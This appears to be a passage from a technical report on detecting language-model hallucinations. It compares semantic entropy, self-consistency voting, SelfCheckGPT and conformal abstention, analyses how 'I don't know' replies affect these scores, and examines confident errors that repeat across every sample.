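Ma and colleagues tested semantic entropy on two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, and compared it with their own method, semantic energy. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese.

| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 |
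| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 |

Semantic entropy did somewhat worse here than in the 2024 study, but the models, questions and estimator all differed, so this doesn't show that it is less effective on newer models in general.

Semantic energy keeps the grouping but replaces the probabilities with the logits of the sampled tokens. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't preserve any information in the overall level of the logits. Ma and colleagues argue that a high level indicates that the model was trained on plenty of similar material. Standard training does not directly constrain that level, because its loss depends only on the probabilities, so the evidence for semantic energy has to come from results like these. Semantic energy is also more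 useful when all the samples agree, because semantic entropy is then always zero.

Most other variants change how the replies are grouped. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) argues that sorting answers into separate groups works poorly when they are long, and uses the similarity between each pair of answers instead. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment model by turning each reply into a vector and grouping nearby vectors. Computing the distances between vectors takes little processing, but two sentences that differ only in a birth year may have very similar vectors, which would matter in the bridge engineer example.

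Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, changed the entropy formula and the probabilities that go into it. They use quadratic Rényi entropy, −ln Σ p², where Σ p² is the chance that two replies drawn at random have the same meaning. They also adjust each reply's probability according to how unstable they estimate it to be, using mathematics from quantum physics. They report consistent gains over earlier methods in 116 experiments, though they tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters.

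*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) samples answers to several rewordings of a question, which can reveal answers that depend on the phrasing. But wording can also change how often a model abstains, so a model that abstains on some rewordings and answers others might not do both when a single wording is repeated.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) criticizes most of these methods for relying on how often one model gives each reply. It instead compares the probabilities that several predictors assign to the same candidate answers. Two predictors might each be certain of a different birth year, and sampling from only one of them would not reveal the disagreement.

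### How the studies treated "I don't know"

Farquhar and colleagues report that they rarely saw refusals from Llama 2, Falcon or Mistral, and they describe no special rule for handling refusals from those models. The README for their published code, *semantic uncertainty*, lists scripts for sampling answers, computing uncertainty and analysing the results, but it doesn't describe such a rule either. An "I don't know" would therefore have been grouped like any other reply.

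GPT-4 declined to answer more often in the biography test, so for that test the researchers set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half the answers to a question contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". This rule makes sense for checking a claim the model has already made, because a model that usually can't confirm its own claim probably invented it. But it makes the uncertainty jump once abstentions pass half. If the rule were applied to ten samples, five abstentions and five identical dates would have an entropy of 0.69, and changing one date to an abstention would raise it to the maximum of 2.30.

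Abstentions also affect how researchers score a detector. In the main experiments, the judge could answer only yes or no when asked whether a reply matched the reference, so "I don't know" would count as wrong. But if a model abstains in every sample, the entropy is zero, which the detection method counts as a sign that the reply is right.

Frequent abstentions could therefore make a good detector look poor. Suppose its AUROC is 0.79 when every reply is an answer. Now suppose a fifth of the replies counted as wrong are abstentions with zero entropy, and half the correct answers also have zero entropy. Each abstention ties with half the correct answers and has lower entropy than the rest, so the AUROC for abstentions against correct answers is 0.25. The overall AUROC falls to 0.68, although the detector is just as good at finding false answers.

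*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a simpler measure, the entropy of the first token. When the comparison included abstentions, this measure did about as well as guessing, or worse, on a Llama model and a Gemma model, perhaps for a similar reason. A classifier that used the model's hidden state did better on all three models tested.

*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) keeps the two outcomes apart. Its judge has a separate label for replies that decline to answer or ask for more information, and the study reports how many there were. Such replies were rare, so its results provide little evidence about models that abstain often.

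### Three sets of ten samples

The counting version shows the effect of abstentions most clearly. Each row below describes ten replies to the question about the bridge engineer, and every date in those replies is false.

| Replies | Entropy with abstention as one meaning | Entropy with abstentions dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 abstentions, 5 different dates | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 9 abstentions, 1 date | 0.33 | 0 |
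| 5 abstentions, the same date 5 times | 0.69 | 0 |

When the model abstains five times and invents five different dates, the semantic entropy is high, so a detector would rightly flag the question.

With nine abstentions and one invented date, the entropy is only 0.33. It is low because the model nearly always gives the same reply, "I don't know", so a user who got the date would be wrong to take the low entropy as support for it. Nine identical dates and one abstention also give 0.33, as do nine identical dates and one different date.

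When the model abstains five times and repeats one false date five times, dropping the abstentions reduces the entropy from 0.69 to 0 and removes the only sign in the ten replies that the date might be wrong.

### Separating the choice to answer from the choice of answer

A short derivation explains all these figures. Let a be the share of abstentions. Among the replies that do answer, let q_j be the share that give answer j, so that answer j makes up (1 − a)q_j of all the replies. The total entropy is

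H = −a ln a − Σ_j (1 − a)q_j ln[(1 − a)q_j]

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the q_j add up to 1, so this becomes

H = [−a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a)] + (1 − a) × [−Σ_j q_j ln q_j]

The total entropy equals the entropy of the choice between abstaining and answering, plus the share of responses that are answers times the entropy among those answers.

| Replies | Entropy of abstaining or answering | Share of answers × entropy among them | Total |
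|---|---|---|---|
| 5 abstentions, 5 different dates | 0.693 | 0.5 × 1.609 = 0.805 | 1.498 |
| 9 abstentions, 1 date | 0.325 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.325 |
| 5 abstentions, the same date 5 times | 0.693 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 abstention, the same date 9 times | 0.325 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.325 |
| 3 abstentions, 7 different dates | 0.611 | 0.7 × 1.946 = 1.362 | 1.973 |

The last row is the example that opened the report, with three abstentions, six wrong dates and the right one.

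The two parts call for different responses. If a model switches between abstaining and giving one date, a search could check that date. If it gives a new date every time, no date is worth checking, and withholding them all is safest. The total entropy doesn't reliably distinguish these situations. Suppose a model abstains in 90% of runs and otherwise picks evenly from thirty years. Its true entropy is 0.325 + 0.1 × 3.40, or 0.67, slightly less than the 0.69 of a model that never abstains and gives one of two dates with equal probability. Yet when the first model names a year, its chance of being right is at most 1 in 30.

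Reporting the abstention share is better than reporting its entropy, which is the same at 10% and 90%. A single answer can't be compared with others, so the zero in the row with nine abstentions and one date is not evidence of consistency. A model that abstains 90% of the time needs about a hundred runs to produce ten answers. Forbidding abstention would take fewer runs, but it changes the prompt, which may change the answers.

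How often a model abstains can also depend heavily on the prompt's wording, as in Ling and colleagues' logic puzzles. Disagreement among the model's answers is more direct evidence that it is guessing.

*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem in models that turn clinical questions into database queries. Results can differ because the question is ambiguous or because the model is unstable on a single reading. The same rule for splitting entropy would separate these two causes, but it doesn't generally hold for the study's version of entropy, which uses graded similarities instead of groups. The study therefore estimates instability directly instead of subtracting ambiguity from the total. The rule also fails for Rényi entropy, which is 1.20 for five abstentions and five different dates. With either measure, researchers can still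 count the abstentions and calculate the entropy of the remaining answers separately.

### Errors in grouping

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the entailment model's decisions by hand on each of two question sets. The model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA, a reading-comprehension set. At a temperature of 1.5, many replies were nonsense, and the model was right in only 61 of 100 checked decisions.

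Occasional errors in comparing replies add up. If ten replies all have the same meaning, the software makes nine comparisons. If each comparison had an independent 7.3% chance of error, about half of such sets would contain at least one reply in the wrong group, and a single misplaced reply raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33. The real rate is probably much lower because many replies are identical word for word and easy to match.

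Other errors arise because the right grouping depends on the question. Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Farquhar and colleagues found that the method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. Their blog post describes the opposite error, in which the software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent even though the question was which of the two encephalitis inflames.

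For the biographies, they relaxed the rule so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This would fix the BSkyB case, but it makes the grouping depend on the order of the samples. Suppose the replies are "1841", "12 March 1841" and "3 May 1841". If "1841" comes first, both full dates match it and all three form one group. If "12 March 1841" comes first, "3 May 1841" contradicts it and starts a second group. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that order can also affect their stricter method when the entailment model makes mistakes, but they saw no noticeable problem in practice.

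Abstentions are hard to group by entailment. "I don't know" describes what the model knows, while "No record of his birth survives" makes a claim about archives, and neither entails the other. Ten abstentions in five different wordings could form five groups of two, with an entropy of 1.61, even though the model declined every time. It is also unclear where to put "I'm not sure, but possibly 1841". It is more reliable to identify the abstentions first, with a classifier or a judge like the one in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, and then group only the answers by meaning.

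### The number of samples and the cost

Ten samples is the usual number. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 and found no significant improvement beyond ten. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a study of the automated judges used to evaluate uncertainty measures, also used ten. The Oxford group says in a blog post that about five are plenty.

A few samples are enough because a detector only has to rank questions. The entropy estimated from ten samples can't exceed 2.30, so a model that guesses evenly among thirty years will score well below its true value of 3.40, but still far above a model that always gives the same year. Counting the distinct meanings also works fairly well. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.9 meanings for questions the model got right and 3.9 for those it got wrong. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

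Small samples often miss rare behaviour. If a model fabricates a date in 10% of runs and abstains in the rest, five samples will miss the fabrication 59% of the time and ten will miss it 35% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) treats the possible meanings as an alphabet of unknown size and tries to account for those the sample missed.

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that scores run from 0 to 1. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), which tests signals for deciding when to pass a question to another model, does the same to compare samples of different sizes. This puts the scores on the same scale, but scores from different numbers of samples are still not comparable. If a model has two equally probable answers, its average score is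 0.50 with two samples, 0.28 with ten and 0.15 with a hundred, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

Temperature also affects the result. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, where the samples varied enough to reveal uncertainty without becoming much less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such settings. But they also applied a top-p cut-off of 0.9, which can remove the first token of an abstention if its probability is below 10%, so rare abstentions might never appear among the samples.

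Generating the replies takes most of the computation. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of ways to decide when to abstain, semantic entropy needed ten replies of up to 64 tokens each, or up to 640 tokens per question, plus the entailment checks. The commit-abstain margin needs only one pass through the prompt. Grouping ten replies takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison takes two entailment checks. However, the entailment model is usually much smaller than the model under test. According to the blog post, the total is roughly ten times the computation of a single answer. For a reasoning model that writes 2,000 tokens before it answers, ten samples would take 20,000 tokens.

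Other signals take less computation. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) used the entropy of the token probabilities within a single reply and got an AUROC of 0.757 across four model families. It used different questions, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.790. The measure also failed on citations, because the models were more confident in invented ones than in real ones. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains small classifiers to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, so it needs repeated sampling only to collect training data.

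## Self-consistency and SelfCheckGPT: using agreement to answer or abstain

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree, but a chatbot still has to show its user one reply. A simple way to choose it is to take the most common answer among the samples.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, applied voting to reasoning problems and called the method self-consistency. The model works through a problem many times at a temperature above zero. Software extracts the final answer from each response, ignores the reasoning that led to it, and returns the most common answer:

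chosen answer = the a that maximises Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

Here a_i is the final answer of response i, and 1(a_i = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise.

In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B did not subtract the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. Self-consistency relies on correct lines of reasoning reaching the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones.

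With 40 responses per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the response's length-normalised probability gave almost the same result (74.1%). Answers with more agreement were also right more often, so Wang and colleagues suggested using low agreement as a sign that a model doesn't know.

Voting is still a standard baseline, but it can reduce accuracy. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of runs and one particular wrong answer in 50%, a vote of 64 runs is right only about 3% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems tested, and that agreement among a few samples did not identify the problems where voting would help. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studies methods that overrule the vote, and counts the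 errors they fix separately from those they introduce, because overall accuracy shows only the net effect.

### Votes that include abstentions

The voting formula assumes that every response ends in an answer from a fixed set, so applying it to a model that abstains requires an added rule for abstentions. Suppose that in ten replies to the question about the bridge engineer, the model abstains four times, gives date A three times, date B twice and date C once.

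| Rule | Result of this vote | Chance that ten new replies lead to abstention |
|---|---|---|
| The most common reply wins, counting "I don't know" as a reply | Abstain | 57% |
| The most common date wins, ignoring abstentions | A, with 3 of 6 votes | under 0.1% |
| A date needs at least half of all ten replies | Abstain | 82% |

The last column assumes that the model's true probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and that the software breaks ties at random. If sampled only once, this model would abstain 40% of the time.

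The first rule treats "I don't know" as one more candidate answer. It abstains here even though six of the ten replies gave a date, because the dates split the vote. If all six had given date A, the rule would have chosen A. The rule makes sense when "unknown" can be the correct answer, as in some logic puzzles. In this example, its result is hardly more consistent across repeated runs than a single reply.

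Ignoring abstentions assumes they are not evidence about which date is right. That is reasonable when a response fails for an unrelated reason. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026), which uses voting on geometry problems, counts a response as abstaining if the software can't extract an answer from it, which could happen because of bad formatting. But if the model declined because it lacked the date, ignoring the abstentions discards useful evidence. For example, if nine responses abstained and one gave a date, this rule would return that date as a unanimous answer.

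The third rule counts an abstention as a vote against every date. It assumes that a model that often abstains on a question is less likely to be right when it does answer. Ling and colleagues argue that a prompt's wording can cause abstentions. When that happens, the rule will withhold answers the model could have given correctly.

Researchers need to record abstentions if they want to compare such rules later. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) shows that knowing which responses were correct is not enough to determine which answer won a vote. When four of ten responses are correct, the correct answer loses if the other six all give the same wrong answer, and wins if they all differ. If three of those six are abstentions and the vote ignores them, at most three responses can agree on a wrong answer, so the correct one wins. On one large set of exam questions, recording the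 number of abstentions and the available answer options more than halved the uncertainty about voting accuracy.

### How well frequency predicts accuracy

In the example vote, date A has 50% of the votes if abstentions are left out and 30% if they are included. It isn't obvious which figure is the better estimate of the chance that A is right.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran a related test in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the OpenAI paper that introduced SimpleQA. They asked models the same question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model tested. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the two were roughly equal, so an answer that appeared in 60 of 100 runs was right about 60% of the time. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, they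 consistently overstated it.

The test doesn't show how to count abstentions, because its prompt asked for the model's "best guess". In the main SimpleQA evaluation, models left between 0.9% (GPT-4o-mini) and 75.3% (Claude 3 Haiku) of questions unattempted. A model that abstains as often as Haiku may give different answers when it is asked to guess.

Wei and colleagues also grouped answers by text instead of meaning, which can lower the measured frequency of the top answer and make an overconfident model look well calibrated. They estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had faulty reference answers or other problems. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later produced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified*.

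Under SimpleQA's grading instructions, "around 100k" counts as not attempted if the correct figure is 120,000, and a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model adds that it isn't sure. A vote that followed these instructions would therefore count some vague answers as abstentions and some very hesitant ones as full votes.

### Checking a response one sentence at a time

Voting works best when answers are short enough for software to match. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses agreement to check longer texts. The model generates a main response at temperature 0, then 20 samples from the same prompt at temperature 1. For each sentence of the main response, a language model checks whether each sample supports it. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1, and any other reply scores 0.5. The sentence's score is the average across the samples, and a high score suggests a fabrication.

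To test this, they had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly false. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the method flags. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 out of 100, compared with 87.5 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. A version that replaced the yes-or-no question with an entailment model scored 92.5 and took less computation. These scores aren't comparable with AUROCs, because guessing would score about 73, matching the percentage of false sentences.

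An abstention counts against the main response's answer, either fully or by half, depending on its score. Suppose the main response gives date A and the ten replies in the example vote serve as the samples. The three that support A each score 0, and the three that give other dates each score 1. The four abstentions don't support A either, so they should each score 1, for an average of 0.7. If the checking model outputs neither yes nor no for them, they each score 0.5, and the average falls to 0.5.

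In the entailment version, an abstention affects the score almost arbitrarily. "I don't know" neither supports nor contradicts a date, so the entailment model should label it neutral. But the score depends only on the ratio of the contradiction and entailment probabilities. If the model gives contradiction a probability of 3%, entailment 1% and neutral 96%, the sample scores 0.75. If contradiction gets 1% and entailment 3%, it scores 0.25.

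SelfCheckGPT could also penalise a justified abstention. If the main response is "I don't know when he was born" and most of the samples name a year, few samples support that sentence, so the method would probably flag it as a fabrication.

### Agreement in recent comparisons

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT with other detectors on two small models, using 200 TriviaQA questions per model. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs. The word-overlap method measures only how much of an answer's wording also appears in the samples.

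| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Token margin | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

With so few questions, the differences between word overlap and the two more elaborate sampling methods could be due to chance. SelfCheckGPT has no clear advantage over counting shared words, at least on short answers.

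In *HalluScan*, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.638, compared with 0.688 for asking the model to rate its own confidence. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* found that disagreement among samples predicted a small model's errors on GSM8K well, with an AUROC of 0.871. On a set of generated sums, however, a rule based only on how hard each sum looked did as well as disagreement without running any model, so disagreement there may have shown only that the question was hard.

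In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Claude 4.5 models 130 prompts each, repeating every prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7. The majority answer was wrong 9.5% of the time when all five answers agreed and 61.6% of the time when any of them differed.

They also had the system abstain when the entropy of the five answers exceeded a threshold. Any threshold up to 0.5 required unanimity, because a four-to-one split has an entropy of just over 0.5. With any of these thresholds, the system answered 81.0% of prompts and was right on 90.5% of those. At 0.6, it also answered when the split was four to one, which raised coverage to 94.2% and lowered accuracy to 84.2%. These figures imply that four-to-one majorities were right slightly less than half the time.

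The overall results probably overstate how well the method works. In 30 of the 130 prompts, the model had to follow a formatting or wording rule, and the software recorded whether the reply obeyed the rule as the "answer". The same check determined whether the reply was correct, so the uncertainty score already contained information about correctness. The AUROC was 0.963 on these prompts, but 0.680 on maths problems and 0.656 on multiple-choice questions. No method based on disagreement can detect the other 40 errors, because all five answers agreed.

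### Setting the threshold from data

A rule such as "at least half" is arbitrary. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, chose the threshold, λ, using questions with known answers. Their system takes a model's greedy answer, samples ten more at a temperature of 0.9, and uses the same model to count how many match the greedy one. It shows the greedy answer if at least λ match and abstains otherwise.

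To set λ, they ran the system on a calibration set of n questions and picked the lowest value for which

n/(n + 1) × L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here L(λ) is the share of calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly, and α is the highest acceptable error rate. Abstentions don't count as errors.

With 99 calibration questions and an α of 10%, the formula allows at most nine wrong answers. If requiring four matches leaves twelve wrong answers and requiring five leaves nine, λ is 5. The 1/(n + 1) term accounts for the possibility that the system will answer the next question wrongly. With fewer than 19 calibration questions, that term alone exceeds 5%, so a system with an α of 5% has to abstain on every question, as happened in tests with 10 and 15 calibration questions.

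The formula guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. This requires the new question and the calibration questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their joint probability, which is true if they are all drawn at random from the same source. A threshold set on popular trivia therefore carries no guarantee for questions about obscure engineers. The guarantee also requires the calibration answers to be marked correctly, and it no longer holds if the developer changes the model or the prompt.

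The guarantee covers errors as a share of all questions the system is asked, including those it doesn't answer. The table shows results for Gemini Pro with the largest calibration sets, and its last column is calculated from the two before it. The system scored agreement by the expected number of matches, computed from the model's token probabilities, so thresholds can be fractional. Temporal Sequences is a set of puzzles about people's schedules.

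| Questions | α | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16% |

On TriviaQA, lowering α from 20% to 10% made the system abstain far more often, yet a larger share of its remaining answers were wrong. The error limit still held because answering fewer questions reduced the total number of errors. With whole-number match counts and an α of 10%, the system abstained on every question because even requiring all ten samples to match left too many errors.

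The effect of the model's own abstentions depends on which prompt the system uses to assess matches. The prompt for the expected number of matches includes an instruction not to count generic answers, so a sampled "I don't know" should add nothing to a date's score, as in the half-of-all-replies rule. The prompt that compares answers in pairs lacks this instruction, so if the greedy answer and all ten samples are "I don't know", they match, and the system shows "I don't know" as its answer. The user sees an abstention, but the calibration counts it as an error because it doesn't match the reference, which can raise the threshold.

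Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, applied a related method to programming. The model writes several programs and some test cases, and the system groups programs that produce the same outputs. It abstains if no group contains a large enough share of the programs, a threshold again set by calibration. The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, though they found that thresholds from one set of tasks also worked well on others.

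### When the decision still flips

Requiring agreement among replies usually makes the decision to answer or abstain more stable than relying on a single run. Suppose a model abstains in 30% of runs and otherwise gives one of thirty birth years, each equally likely. A single run fabricates a date most of the time. If the system answers only when at least five of ten replies give the same year, it abstains in all but about 1 in 20,000 cases.

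The improvement is smaller when the model repeatedly gives the same date. The next table assumes that it either gives that date or abstains, and again requires five of ten replies.

| Chance of the date in one reply | Two single replies differ | Two ten-reply decisions differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% |
| 70% | 42% | 9% |
| 90% | 18% | under 0.1% |

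When the date's probability is far from the threshold, repeated decisions are nearly always the same. When it is at the threshold, sampling ten replies barely makes the decision more consistent. Sampling more replies narrows the range of probabilities where the decision is unstable but doesn't eliminate it. With 100 replies and a threshold of 50, two decisions would almost never differ if the date's probability were 30%. They would differ about 30% of the time if it were 45%, and half the time if it were 50%.

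Conformal calibration moves the unstable range to wherever the threshold λ falls. Recalibrating with new questions may also change λ, which can change the decision on any question whose match count lies between the old and new thresholds.

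## When every sample gives the same false answer

Methods that rely on disagreement between samples cannot detect an error that appears in every sample. If a model gives the same wrong birth year for the bridge engineer in all ten runs, the semantic entropy is zero, the vote is unanimous, and the answer passes any agreement threshold.

### How often ten replies agree

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten replies to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten replies fell into one group. The entropy for those questions was always zero, so sampling methods had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

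The 40% figure is less certain, because Liu's main grouping method doesn't compare meanings. It groups two replies together if at least 40% of their pairs of adjacent characters match. "He was born in 1841" and "He was born in 1847" share 89% of their pairs, so the method would count two different fabrications as one answer. Grouping by embedding vectors raised the share of questions with a single group to 79%. With entailment models, which often split replies that differ only in detail, the share was 6% to 9% on a 200-question subset.

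Liu also cut replies off at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered the share that produced a single group from 32% to 8%, partly because longer replies have fewer character pairs in common. Raising the temperature helped less. At a temperature of 1.5, 38% of the 50 questions tested still produced a single group, with five samples each.

### How training narrows the answers

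Base models, which have had only pretraining, give far more varied answers to a repeated question than the assistants developers build from them. Liu compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 of the questions. All ten replies fell into a single group for 1.0% of these questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned one. On average, the ten replies formed 9.3 groups for the base model and 3.6 for the tuned one.

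Liu tested two model families with public intermediate versions to find out which stage of training was responsible. Both went through supervised training and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the better-rated one more likely. One of the families, Tulu 3, also had reinforcement learning in its last stage.

| Stage | Zephyr: one group | Zephyr: average groups | Tulu 3: one group | Tulu 3: average groups |
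|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 9.28 | 0% | 9.46 |
| Supervised | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0% | 9.02 |
| Preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that preference training is the main cause, but these figures support that only weakly. Zephyr's rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a difference of five questions, and supervised training reduced its average number of groups by about as much as preference training did. In Tulu 3, the average rose in the last stage. Qwen3-14B has no public supervised-only version, so the study can't show which stage produced its 28.5%.

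In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran an independent test on three versions of Olmo 3 7B that share a base model. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised | Preference | Reinforcement | Diversity left |
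|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Preference training removed a lot of variety from Instruct but very little from Think, which had already lost most of its variety in supervised training. Think's supervised examples came from only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this narrow source explains the early loss. Making Think answer without reasoning did not restore the variety. So there is good evidence that post-training reduces variety, but which stage reduces it most depends on the training recipe.

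Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. On GSM8K, the school maths test, the base model was right on 56% of single attempts and Think on 93%. The loss is more worrying on TruthfulQA, where Think's diversity fell by 79%.

The earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty shows how this can happen without the model learning anything new. Suppose a base model gives a popular answer in 80% of runs and a rival answer in the rest. Ten runs will all give the popular answer about 11% of the time. If raters prefer that answer by one unit of reward and β is 0.5, training multiplies its odds by 7.4. Its probability rises to 97%, and ten runs will then all give it about 72% of the time. The calculation is the same whether the popular answer is true or false.

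According to the theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), ordinary pretraining should leave a model calibrated over the meanings of its answers, but reinforcement learning can break that calibration.

### Why models repeat misconceptions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that semantic entropy barely separated true from false answers on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models.

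Every sample may repeat a popular misconception because, unlike a stranger's birthday, it may appear thousands of times in the training text. If 97% of the relevant passages repeat the myth and the model matches that proportion, ten samples will all repeat it 74% of the time. Semantic entropy will then be low, because it measures how strongly the model favours an answer, even if that answer is false.

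This failure is specific to certain kinds of question. When Cho and colleagues used Qwen2-7B's own estimates to tell true answers from false ones, the AUROC was 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets but 0.48 on TruthfulQA. Classifiers trained on hidden states did much better on TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94 across the four models tested, though they judged answers the researchers supplied rather than ones the models wrote.

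Larger models don't necessarily make fewer of these errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took one greedy answer and 15 samples per question from nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They counted an error as consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, but consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the bigger models' mistakes.

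### Confident errors despite knowing the answer

A model can also repeat a false answer when it can produce the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They then changed the wording around the question. When asked for Greenland's national animal, Llama 3.1 8B first gave the correct answer, the polar bear, but it switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

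Such changes produced errors on 3% to 14% of the questions that the models had answered correctly six times. The models made between 9% and 43% of those errors with high certainty. To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers shifted the models' internal activations towards those typical of correct answers. This fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on these questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the models had never answered correctly.

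Repeating the altered prompt might never reveal the polar bear, but changing the wording could. Some confident errors survive rewording, though. In an earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), Llama's high-certainty errors on TriviaQA under two different prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors. Instruction tuning also made errors look more certain. In one test, the first-token probability was at least 0.5 for about a fifth of Mistral's errors, and at least 0.9 for about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors.

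### Signals that remain when samples agree

Tan and colleagues tested several detectors separately on consistent and inconsistent errors. The table averages their AUROCs over four models and two question sets. The hidden-state classifiers were trained on one set and tested on the other. The last row adds a classifier that uses a second model's hidden state.

| Detector | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
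|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Classifiers on two models | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy scores below 0.5 on consistent errors because some correct answers vary between samples and so get a higher uncertainty score than errors that never vary.

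Token probabilities help a little here because they can distinguish cases that ten samples can't. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 on one question and 0.999 on another, ten samples will often be unanimous on both. On the TruthfulQA questions with a single group, Liu got an AUROC of 0.603 from the average entropy of the token probabilities in one reply. But in half of the test's categories, this entropy tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so it can also mislead.

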